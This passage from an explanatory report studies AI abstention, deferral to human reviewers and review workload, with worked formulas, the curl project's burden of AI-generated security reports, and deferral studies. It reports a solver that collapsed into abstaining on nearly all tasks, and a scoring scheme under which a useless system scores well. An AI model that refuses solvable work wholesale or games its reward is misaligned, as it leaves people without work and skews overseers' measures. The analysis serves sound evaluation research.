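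#### Forcing the solver to answer

The researchers also tested whether the solver was abstaining on the right tasks by blocking its abstention response, which forced it to attempt everything. On LiveCodeBench, it failed 99% of the tasks it had originally abstained on, compared with 85% of all tasks. On the validation tasks, the figures were 86% and 58%. The solver had therefore abstained on tasks it was more likely to fail, although it would have solved about one in seven of the validation tasks it skipped.

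Even so, the system's total value on LiveCodeBench was lower than that of the untrained model, the solver trained alone and the system with right-or-wrong rewards. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to too many abstentions. The values in the table show how abstaining could lower the total even though 99% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. If the auditor catches a share c of wrong programs, the average wrong program is worth 0.5c − (1 − c), or 1.5c − 1. This exceeds the 0.1 for abstaining when c is above about 73%. Abstentions can therefore explain the lower value only if the auditor caught more than that share, in which case the solver could have raised the total by submitting programs that were almost certain to fail.

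A useless system can even score well under the table's values. Suppose a solver attempts every task and gets 84% wrong, and the auditor flags every program. The average value is 0.37, although the system never releases a program as correct. Abstaining on every task would also produce nothing usable, but would score only 0.1.

Agarwal and colleagues say that the values mainly express an order of preference, but the controller averages them, so their exact sizes matter. The value of 0.5 for a caught error also assumes that catching it is useful. When they gave the auditor's test back to each solver for another attempt, the adaptively trained solver repaired 10 programs and broke 13 that had been right, while the solver trained with right-or-wrong rewards repaired 15 and broke 4.

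#### Collapse into abstention

Rewarding abstention can also lead a solver to abstain on almost every task. In another run, the researchers trained the solver alone, with a reward of 1 for a right program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for abstaining. After training, it abstained on 97.5% of the validation samples and on all 400 LiveCodeBench tasks. Only 1% of its validation samples were wrong, far fewer than with the adaptive method, but only 1.5% were right.

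The solver did poorly even by its own rewards, which should have made it attempt any task it had more than a 10% chance of solving. It earned about 0.11 per validation task. The adaptively trained solver got about 42% right when forced to attempt everything, which would have earned it 0.42 under the same rewards. The first solver did not recover, probably because it could learn nothing from a group of identical abstentions, as in the logic-puzzle experiment in *Honesty over Accuracy*. Agarwal and colleagues cite three other studies in which fixed rewards for abstaining led to a similar collapse.

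#### The assumed cost of an abstention

The value of 0.1 for abstaining also rests on an unstated assumption about what happens next. In the coding experiments, the task ends when the solver abstains. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a broader scheme in which a judge, who may be a person, reviews every flagged answer and a random sample of the other answers, but no abstentions. If the problem still needs solving, a person has to take it up, and the study does not measure how long this takes.

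The burden of handling abstentions would lower the threshold for answering, as any penalty for abstaining does. Without an auditor, the threshold is 55% under the table's values. If that burden lowered the value of an abstention to −0.5, the threshold would fall to 25%.

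## Counting the review work each failure creates

Anyone who runs a solver can estimate the burden of its failures in hours. Suppose it gets N problems, answers a share k of them correctly and a share w wrongly, and abstains on the remaining share a. People take up a share s of the abstentions and need T hours to solve each one. They also check a share q of the answers (the audit rate), spending v hours on a correct answer and u hours on a wrong one. The review load in hours is then

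N[a·s·T + q(k·v + w·u)]

The same checking rate q applies to correct and wrong answers because nobody can tell them apart before checking. If the checks catch every wrong answer they cover, and people then solve those problems themselves, solving them adds N·q·w·T hours. The other N·w(1 − q) wrong answers go undetected. Real reviewers also miss some errors in the answers they check, so the true number is higher.

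### A thousand problems

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 problems, a person needs two hours to solve each problem and half an hour to check any answer. One solver, the guesser, is right on 30%, wrong on 69% and abstains on 1%. A cautious solver is right on 28%, wrong on 12% and abstains on 60%. o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini differed in a similar way on SimpleQA.

| What people do | Hours, guesser | Hours, cautious solver | Errors released, guesser | Errors released, cautious solver |
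|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every answer, solve every failed problem | 1,895 | 1,640 | 0 | 0 |
| Check every answer, drop every failed problem | 495 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Check nothing, solve the abstentions | 20 | 1,200 | 690 | 120 |

In the first row, people spend most of their time solving the problems the AI failed to solve, and this time hardly differs between the two solvers. The guesser's 700 failures take 1,400 hours, and the cautious solver's 720 take 1,440. The solvers differ in how much checking they require. People have to check all 990 of the guesser's answers to find the 690 that are wrong. The cautious solver abstains on 600 problems, which go straight to someone who can solve them, so people have only 400 answers to check.

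If nobody checks the answers, the guesser appears to need one-sixtieth as many human hours as the cautious solver, but most of that apparent saving is work that nobody has done. The cautious solver takes 1,180 more hours and releases 570 fewer errors, which is about two hours per error avoided. Those hours also produce solutions, so people end up with 880 correct solutions with the cautious solver and only 310 with the guesser.

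The comparison is fairer when both solvers release the same number of errors. To reduce the guesser's released errors to 120, people would have to check a random 83% of its answers and solve the 570 problems where they found a mistake. That would take about 1,569 hours in total, compared with 1,200 for the cautious solver, and both would end with 880 correct solutions.

The second row fits problems that nobody would have worked on without the solver, so a failure leaves them unsolved. The relevant measure is then the number of answers people must check for each correct one, which is (k + w)/k, or one divided by one minus the selective risk. People must check 3.3 answers per correct one from the guesser and 1.4 from the cautious solver. At a selective risk of 86%, they must check about seven.

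*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI tools that look for security flaws in open-source software. The measure counts accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time instead of candidate flaws per dollar. In the second row of the table, the cautious solver gives 1.4 correct answers per hour of checking and the guesser gives 0.6, although the guesser gives 20 more correct answers in total.

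### When a solver saves time

Without any solver, people would need 2,000 hours to solve all 1,000 problems. If they check every answer and solve every failed problem, the guesser therefore saves 105 hours and the cautious solver 360. In general, the saving is

N[k(T − v) − w·u]

The formula has no term for abstentions because an abstention leaves the person with the same problem to solve as before, and takes only a moment to read. A correct answer replaces T hours of solving with v hours of checking, and a wrong answer adds u hours of checking to a problem that someone still has to solve.

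In this setting, the penalty λ from Chow's rule can therefore be calculated instead of guessed. It is u/(T − v), which is one third here, so a solver should answer if it has a better than 25% chance of being right. When correct and wrong answers take equally long to check, this threshold is v/T. The guesser gives 590 more answers than the cautious solver but only 20 more correct ones, about 3% of the extra answers.

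Over-abstention wastes T − v hours for every correct answer withheld, which is an hour and a half here. People can avoid some of this waste by checking the withheld answers, if the pipeline has kept them. The verifier in *Theoria* declined 80 answers, 58 of them right. At the times assumed here, solving all 80 problems again would take 160 hours, while checking the answers and solving only the 22 problems with wrong answers would take 84.

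Solvers fail more often on harder problems, and each failure takes people longer to handle. Suppose people need 20 hours to solve a problem and five to check an answer, and each solver is right on only 5% of problems. If the guess rates stay about the same, the guesser is wrong on 94% and the cautious solver on 16%. Finishing 1,000 problems then takes people 23,950 hours with the guesser, 20,050 with the cautious solver, and 20,000 with no solver. Even the cautious solver no longer saves time, because only 24% of its answers are right.

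This result depends on the ratio of checking time to solving time, which varies a lot between fields. If people could check an answer in one hour instead of five, the cautious solver would save 790 hours, and the guesser would save 10.

### Measured times for checking and solving

Few studies measure both the time to do a task and the time to check a model's attempt at it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of professional work such as preparing documents and spreadsheets, comes close. For a set of 220 tasks, experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes to do one themselves. Monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes for an expert to assess a model's attempt. Checking therefore took about 27% as long as doing the work, similar to the 25% in the example above.

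The study then calculated how much faster an expert would work with each model. If the model gets one attempt, the expert reviews its draft and redoes the whole task if the draft isn't good enough. If the model gets repeated attempts, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one passes. A draft passes only if a grader prefers it to a human expert's work. The last column is one divided by the pass rate.

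| Model | Drafts that pass | Speed-up, one attempt | Speed-up, repeated attempts | Reviews per passing draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× | 2.6 |

Using GPT-4o slows the expert down, while using o4-mini, which is just above the 27% threshold, takes about as long as working without it. Asking GPT-4o for more drafts slows the expert further, because reviewing eight drafts takes more than twice as long as doing the task. Drafting takes little time by comparison, about four and a half minutes for GPT-5.

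If GPT-5 had abstained on exactly the 61% of tasks where its draft didn't pass, the expert would have skipped those reviews. By the same figures, the one-attempt speed-up would have risen from 1.12 to about 1.38. This is an upper limit on the gain from abstaining, because no real solver abstains that precisely.

The pass mark is also strict. When other experts re-rated the drafts that had lost to human work, they most often called them acceptable but weaker, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only the drafts rated "bad" or "catastrophic" needed redoing, GPT-5's speed-up would be about 2.2. But the calculation assumes that review catches every bad draft, and it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. GDPval also found that pass rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the average probably overstates the models' performance on the hardest work.

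Better models can't remove the checking time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if experts review every draft, GPT-5 could make them at most 3.6 times faster on these tasks, even if it were never wrong. To get a larger speedup, people have to check faster or leave some answers unchecked.

### Leaving some answers unchecked

Whether skipping checks is worthwhile depends on how much work an escaped error creates later. Lijo divides the time a tool saves by the number of extra errors it lets through, and calls the result the break-even defect cost. In the 1,000-problem example, the equivalent figure is about two hours per error, so the cautious solver is the better choice if an error would take longer than that to deal with later.

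Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working without the model took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the answer right. Those given the model and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. The model saved 47 minutes for each extra wrong answer, so it was worth using only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes, which is longer than the whole task took without help.

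Lijo also derives an error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. Suppose a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find an error when there is one, fixing it takes R minutes, and an undetected error takes up c minutes later. If a share e of the answers are wrong, the first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about e/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore saves time only if e is above κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this threshold is about 0.85%.

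Very few solvers are that reliable on hard problems, and showing with 95% confidence that one is would take 352 checked answers without a mistake. Above an error rate of 0.85%, improving the solver saves less checking than one might expect, because a careful reviewer still has to look for the rarer errors. In Lijo's model, cutting the error rate from 30% to 3% shortens the best checking time by only about 11.5 minutes per answer, whereas an abstention removes the check.

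A partial audit can find many more errors if reviewers use a confidence score to choose which answers to check, rather than picking them at random. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a model to determine from medical trial reports whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. The model answered 92.7% of 1,218 test questions correctly. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence scores, only 2.6% were wrong.

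Per thousand questions, the solver makes about 73 errors, with 21 among its 800 confident answers and 52 among the other 200. A person who checks those 200 finds an error in about one of every four, while checking 200 answers at random would find only about 15 errors. The 21 errors among the confident answers are still released, so checking only the other 200 suits a reader who can tolerate a few errors.

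AI systems with similar accuracy can require different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as deciding whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. A case goes to a clinician when the system's stated confidence falls below a threshold. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% reliability for people and AI together, clinicians had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

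The system with slightly higher accuracy requires 96 more reviews per thousand cases because its confidence predicted its errors less well. This result depends on an assumption about how often clinicians resolve the cases they receive. The study's cost formula also weights every review equally, although cases with low confidence may well take longer to review.

### The curl project's security reports

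The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, has received many security reports based on wrong answers from AI tools. Anyone can submit a report, and the maintainers have to check each one. When a tool finds no flaw, usually nobody files a report, so the abstention takes none of the maintainers' time.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Daniel Stenberg (2025), the founder and lead developer of curl, described the project's security review load in July 2025. The project was getting about two reports a week. About 5% were genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% were "AI slop", worthless reports that a language model had produced. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, for perhaps 30 minutes each and sometimes up to three hours.

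A report therefore took 1.5 to 2 person-hours if the check was short, and 9 to 12 if it was long. Only one report in 20 described a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent at least 30 to 40 person-hours on checks for each genuine vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up all of that time.

The hours are a maintainer's estimates and were not logged. About four of the 20 reports for each genuine vulnerability were recognisable AI slop, and reviewing them would have taken 6 to 8 of the 30 to 40 hours. Stenberg suspected that AI had helped to write some of the other bad reports, but could not be sure.

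The ratio got worse over the following months. In a talk in early 2026, Stenberg estimated that one report in six had once described a real flaw, but that only one in 20 or 30 now did, according to LWN. Better writing also made false reports slower to dismiss. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* quotes his complaint from January 2024 that a report takes longer to research and discard when it appears to have a point. In the formula, u rises when a solver becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

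AI tools were also finding real flaws. In his weekly email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg mentioned six reports that week, two of them clearly slop and one a real problem. AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

The project stopped paying for reports in February 2026 and changed how it received them in March. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports were genuine vulnerabilities. The team now had to check six or seven reports to find one vulnerability, about a third as many as in mid-2025. The total review work still rose because reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that more than one report was arriving each day and that he was spending almost every working day on them.

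Correct reports also take more time than v in the formula allows for. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, someone has to write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and draft a public advisory. This work makes curl safer, unlike the hours spent on slop, but it takes up the same few people's time. In an email of 5 June 2026, Stenberg apologised that security reports had kept him from reviewing pending changes. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg (2026) writes that the maintainers could then get back to that work and felt relieved within days.

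In October the project made reports of less serious flaws public so that more people could help. Stenberg acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report. A reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, can reduce that work, because otherwise the maintainers have to write one. But people have to check reproducers too. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports in open-source projects, found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers and 5.14% of others.

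In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. The team therefore checked nine reports for each vulnerability and about 1.1 for each real fault, counting bugs and vulnerabilities together. Most of the reports identified real faults but overstated their severity, so the team had to assess all 45 to find the five that needed an advisory.

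The completely wrong report was about correct code, and the maintainers would have created the vulnerability it described if they had switched to the suggested replacement.

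## Routing cases to reviewers who have limited time

Anyone could send curl a report, so its maintainers had little control over how many they had to check. A team that runs its own solver can choose which cases reach its reviewers. The best choice depends on how long a review takes, how often reviewers make mistakes, and how many other cases are waiting.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss L, a review costs c, and the final answer after review is wrong with probability e. If the solver's answer is wrong with probability p, releasing it loses pL on average. Deferring it costs c for the review plus eL for the reviewer's own mistakes. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

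p > c/L + e

This is Chow's rule with a charge for deferral that includes the reviewer's mistakes.

With c = 50, L = 1,000 and e = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.10, so the system should release an answer automatically only if its confidence is above 90%. Releasing an answer with 88% confidence would lose 120 on average, while deferring it would lose 100. If e rises to 0.15, the average loss from deferring rises to 200 and the threshold falls to 80%, so the system should release the same answer.

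Higher stakes raise the threshold only up to a point, because c/L shrinks towards zero as L grows but e stays the same. Even if an error would cost a million, there is no point in deferring answers that are more reliable than the reviewer.

The value of e should be the reviewer's error rate on the cases the system would defer, which may be well above the reviewer's average because those cases tend to be hard. If reviewers get 30% of them wrong, the system in this example should defer only answers with more than a 35% chance of being wrong.

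### How a queue builds up

The rule covers one case at a time, as if a reviewer were always free. Suppose reviewers can complete 10 cases a day and A cases arrive each day, both on average. If arrivals and review times vary at random, the simplest queueing model gives a mean time from arrival to completion of 1/(10 − A) days. That is half a day at 8 arrivals a day, one day at 9 and two days at 9.5. At 10 or more, the backlog keeps growing. Delays occur even below 10 because reviewers cannot use idle time from a quiet day to review cases on a busy one.

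A threshold that makes sense for each case can therefore defer more cases than the reviewers can handle. The decision system that Allahyar and colleagues tested, which is based on a language model, keeps 56.0% of its answers at a threshold of 90% and 67.9% at 80%. Suppose it handles 25 cases a day. At 90%, the threshold based on the costs above, it defers 11 cases a day and the backlog grows by about one case daily. After 50 working days, about 50 cases are waiting and a new case takes about five days to get through review. At 80%, it defers 8 cases a day and review takes half a day on average, including the wait. The lower threshold releases about three more answers a day, and about one more wrong answer every two days.

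A better approach is to include delay in the cost of a review. Each extra case waits its turn and delays the cases behind it. In this queueing model, one more case adds a total of 10/(10 − A)² days of delay. In the table, each day of delay to a case has an assumed cost of 5, and the other costs are unchanged.

| Cases deferred per day | Mean time to completion | Total delay from one more case | Confidence needed for automatic release |
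|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 days | 2.5 days | 89% |
| 9 | 1 day | 10 days | 85% |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 40 days | 70% |

At 9.5 cases a day, an extra case spends two days in the system on average but adds 40 days of delay across all cases. Lowering the threshold also reduces the number of deferred cases, so a team has to find a threshold that is consistent with the number of cases it defers. For the system with 25 cases a day, that threshold is between 80% and 90%.

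### Choosing which cases to review

Reviewers who can't check every answer should start with those where an hour of review prevents the largest loss. A review prevents an average loss of L(p − e), where L is the loss if the answer is wrong, p is the chance that it's wrong before review, and e is the chance that it's still wrong afterward. Suppose a routine answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, would cost 1,000 if wrong, and takes an hour to review. A more important answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, would cost 10,000, and takes two hours. If e is 0.05 for both, reviewing the routine answer prevents a loss of 350 per hour and reviewing the important one prevents 500. The important answer should therefore go first, although ranking by confidence alone would put it second. If the important answer took five hours to review, the review would prevent only 200 per hour, and the routine answer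 should go first.

A team can also set a fixed budget, such as 10 reviews a day, and defer only the highest-ranked cases. This keeps the queue short, but on a day with many hard problems the system releases answers that it would have deferred on a quiet day. A budget set as a share of cases protects reviewers less, because their workload doubles when the number of cases doubles.

Some cases should get neither a review nor an answer. Suppose leaving a problem unsolved counts as a loss of 150. If no reviewer is free, the system should release answers with less than a 15% chance of being wrong and drop the rest. When the solver has abstained, there may be no answer to release, so the problem has to wait or stay unsolved.

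Social media companies face this shortage of reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures showing that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. Platforms commonly score each post for harmfulness and send posts that score between two fixed thresholds to a reviewer. The queue overflows when many borderline posts arrive at once, but when few arrive, reviewers have spare time while the software misjudges posts just outside the thresholds.

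Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that sends a post for review only if the weighted loss a review could prevent exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. Their evidence comes from theory and simulations of content moderation and does not involve language models.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to language models. They ran small Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions, and used agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence score. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. One question arrived each round, and the simulated expert had a 35% chance of completing a review before the next question arrived. If reviews were instant, the best policy would send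 the expert every answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With the queue, it sends only answers with less than about a 69% chance, and the threshold falls further as the queue fills.

The system starts with no data on how well agreement predicts correctness, and it gets data only from the answers it defers to a reviewer. If a few reviewed answers at one level of agreement happen to be correct, the system may overestimate accuracy at that level and release every later answer there, so no further reviews would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using pessimistic estimates of accuracy until enough reviews have come in.

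This learning mattered most on the medical questions. Even when all 20 samples agreed, the 4-billion-parameter model was right only 79% of the time. A router that treated the agreement rate as the probability of a correct answer had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. On the mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative, that router was competitive with the main learning method. The simulated expert was always right, so the experiment does not show how reviewer mistakes would change these results.

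### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold also doesn't account for reviewers being better at some kinds of cases than others. "Learning to defer" trains the router on where people do better than the model. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machines, defines the total loss as the machine's loss on the cases it keeps plus the person's loss on the cases it hands over. The goal of training is to minimize this total.

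For example, suppose a solver gets 20% of both algebra and geometry problems wrong, while a reviewer gets 5% of the algebra and 30% of the geometry wrong. If the solver is equally confident about both, a confidence threshold treats them alike. A router can learn to send the algebra problems to the reviewer and leave the geometry to the solver.

Saketos and colleagues explain that the original methods train the model and the router together, while some later ones train only the router. Training only the router is more practical for large language models, which most users cannot retrain. Like calibrating a threshold, both approaches need many cases with known answers, but they also need evidence of how well people do on those cases.

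The basic method doesn't limit the number of deferred cases. Some versions do, for example by dividing cases among several experts who each have a maximum workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets lower and upper limits on human work and models how a reviewer's performance changes as the workload builds up. Its router takes each new case and the reviewer's workload so far as input, so it could send a case to a fresh reviewer but leave a similar one to the AI later in the shift. The system classifies images and does not use a language model.

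### Trying again before asking a person

In a cascade, a case that one solver can't settle goes to a second attempt or a stronger model before it goes to a person. Many cascades are meant to cut computing costs by using a cheap model first and an expensive one only when confidence is low. They can also save reviewers' time if the later answers are reliable enough.

The cost rule applies again at each stage. Suppose a solver abstains on 100 problems, and a stronger model then answers 40 of them and gets 4 wrong. At the original costs, releasing those 40 answers loses 4,000, the same as giving the 40 problems to a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time. If the stronger model gets more than 4 wrong, the reviewer is the better choice. The stronger model's accuracy on all problems is a poor guide to this choice because it receives only problems that were hard for the first solver.

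*Post-Abstention* (Varshney and Baral, 2023), an early study of second attempts, is now mainly of historical interest. It used BERT-mini, a language model with only 11 million parameters, to answer questions about short passages. When BERT-mini abstained, another model re-examined its ten most likely answers. At one threshold, this raised coverage from 69.9% to 80.9% and selective risk from 21.9% to 24.8%. About 44% of the additional answers were therefore wrong, compared with about 51% if the original threshold had been lowered to reach the same coverage.

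Varshney and Baral also considered showing a person between two and five candidate answers. Choosing from a list could take less time than solving the problem. But the study had no human participants, and its calculation assumed that a person would pick the right answer whenever it was on the list.

A larger model does not always improve a cascade. Li passed the least confident answers of a 4-billion-parameter model, trained to read medical trial reports, to the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. This lowered the estimated accuracy at every deferral rate tested. Gemma had no special training for the task and was less accurate on it overall, so Li released the smaller model without a cascade.

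Cascades also change the mix of cases that reach people, probably by removing the quicker ones. If a cascade cuts deferrals from 9.5 to 8 a day, the queueing model predicts that the mean time falls from two days to half a day. But if the remaining cases take 10% longer on average, reviewers can complete only about 9.1 a day, and the mean time falls only to about 0.9 days.

### Automation and review costs on 15 datasets

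*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compared deferral rules on 15 datasets, including records of loan defaults, card fraud and truck failures. It used seven kinds of conventional classifier, such as decision-tree ensembles and logistic regression, but no language models. In most of the datasets, the classifier must detect an uncommon, costly event. The penalty is 10 for missing one and 1 for a false alarm.

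The method lists every plausible label for a case. If the list has exactly one label, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person decides. The standard version aims to include the correct label in 90% of all cases, but did so for only 30.5% of the uncommon events. Setting a separate threshold for each label raised this to 92.2%. The standard version failed because common cases dominate the average, which is also why an error bound for all questions can fail on the hard ones.

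The published average costs appear to leave out the cost of reviews. One rule sends 71.9% of cases to reviewers at an average cost of 0.021 per case, which is possible only if reviews cost almost nothing. The last two columns of the table add a cost for each review, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Rule | Cases reviewed | Cost per case, free reviews | Cost per case, reviews at 0.25 | Cost per case, reviews at 0.50 |
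|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based threshold, no deferral | 0% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Separate standard for each label | 38.3% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| More cautious "cost-controlled" version | 71.9% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

When each review counts as a loss of 0.25, the most cautious rule has the lowest total loss. At 0.50 it has the highest, and the middle rule's total is only slightly lower than that of full automation. The cautious rule's additional reviews each prevent a loss of about 0.36, so they reduce the total only if a review counts as a smaller loss than that.

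Singh and colleagues report a larger benefit, a saving of 38.6%. At a review price of 0.50, they put the cautious rule's cost at 0.313 per case and the threshold's at 0.510. These figures are hard to reconcile with the published average cost of 0.340 for the threshold. Reviewing 71.9% of cases would also cost about 0.36 per case before counting any errors. The two sets of results may come from different settings, so the reported saving is not a safe basis for planning.

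They also report that deferral still saved money as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time. If there are too few reviewers, they suggest accepting a higher error rate so that fewer cases need review, which works like a fixed review budget.

### Judging a model together with its reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues' READY framework treats a model and its reviewers as one system. If the system releases a share k of answers without review, a share r of those are right, and people correctly resolve a share h of the rest, its reliability is

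kr + (1 − k)h

The researchers applied this to agents built on language models, using the 750 audits of patient records described earlier. Some records don't support a definite verdict, so an agent that correctly answers "indeterminate" counts as successful. Deferring the case is a separate decision based on the agent's stated confidence.

They chose each system's threshold on half of the audits and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if its reliability was at least 76% with 95% confidence. A threshold that barely reaches the target on the first half may do so by luck, so they aimed five percentage points higher. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

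The table shows five of the 16 systems. Accuracy without review comes from the first half of the audits, and the other figures come from the second half. The last column gives the minimum share of deferred cases that people must resolve correctly for the system to qualify.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Reviewer success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
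| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No rate is enough |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76% |

Sonnet 5 requires roughly 2.3 reviews for each error avoided, and GPT-5.4 requires 3.9. With 30 audits a day, Sonnet would defer about 9 and GPT-5.4 about 12, so a team that can complete 10 reviews a day could keep up with Sonnet but not GPT-5.4.

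GLM-5.2 needs the fewest reviews, but its estimated reliability is too close to the target for it to qualify. Better reviewers would not change this, because reviewers see only 10.9% of the cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five distinct confidence values across all its audits, so the threshold could not separate its answers finely enough. It met the target with the margin only when every case was reviewed.

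A 76% target also leaves many errors uncorrected. For every 100 audits with Sonnet 5, people review about 30, and about 11 wrong answers are released without review. Another three are wrong after review, assuming people correctly resolve 90% of the cases they receive.

No clinicians reviewed the deferred cases in this study, which instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. No system's released answers were more than 90% right at any threshold either, so overall reliability cannot exceed 90%, however many cases people review. To reach a target of 85%, every system had to defer more than 90% of its cases.

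## How well reviewers handle the cases they are sent

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would correctly resolve 90% of the audits they received, and Saketos and colleagues simulated an expert who was never wrong. In experiments, real people were less accurate than either assumption, and their accuracy depended partly on what they learned about the model's own attempt.

### When a model defers to a person

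*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) used photographs from motion-triggered camera traps in the Serengeti. The task was to decide whether a photograph contained an animal, which is hard when the animal is distant, camouflaged or only partly in view. An AI model scored each photograph, and the system deferred to a person when the score fell in a range where people were more reliable than the model. At the chosen setting, it deferred about 1% of photographs.

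The researchers recruited 198 people online, explained the task and the AI model, and gave them ten practice examples, including one the model got wrong. Each person then judged 80 photographs, 20 with each of four kinds of message. The model had deferred on all 80, but the researchers did not tell participants this in advance. The last two figures in the table follow from the published averages.

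| What participants saw with the photograph | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| Notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

People's accuracy rose by 3.5 points when they knew that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photograph, but the researchers had no timing data to test this.

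Seeing the model's prediction lowered people's accuracy overall. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on half of them. Where it was right, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points. Where it was wrong, accuracy fell by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. The gain was smaller than the loss because people already agreed with many of the model's correct predictions.

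People and the model also tended to fail on the same photographs. Without seeing the prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. On the wider collection, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the people were different and the 80 photographs were specially selected. But a team that used the volunteers' average error rate of 4% in its deferral rule would defer far too many cases.

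Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew the model had deferred, but Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other data or levels of expertise.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a less welcome effect in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur together and need different treatments. A conventional AI model predicted each cause separately. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only decisions where the system withheld a prediction or would have done so.

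| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians lost 12 points of accuracy when they saw the predictions, and withholding the predictions recovered 5 of those points. The remaining 7-point gap could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still shown may also have drawn their attention to other diseases. Every clinician saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed too.

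Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, so practice may help. Whether or not it does, a calculation that treats an abstention as if no AI had been involved can misestimate the reviewer's errors.

### Auditing answers that are mostly right

If a solver or its verifier is good, a person who audits the released answers reads mostly correct work. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical mathematician who has to read 100 AI-written papers to find the one flawed paper, and may still miss it if the error is subtle. The paper argues this without testing it, but psychologists have measured how well people find rare targets.

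In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in displays of overlapping pictures. A later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, reports that they missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

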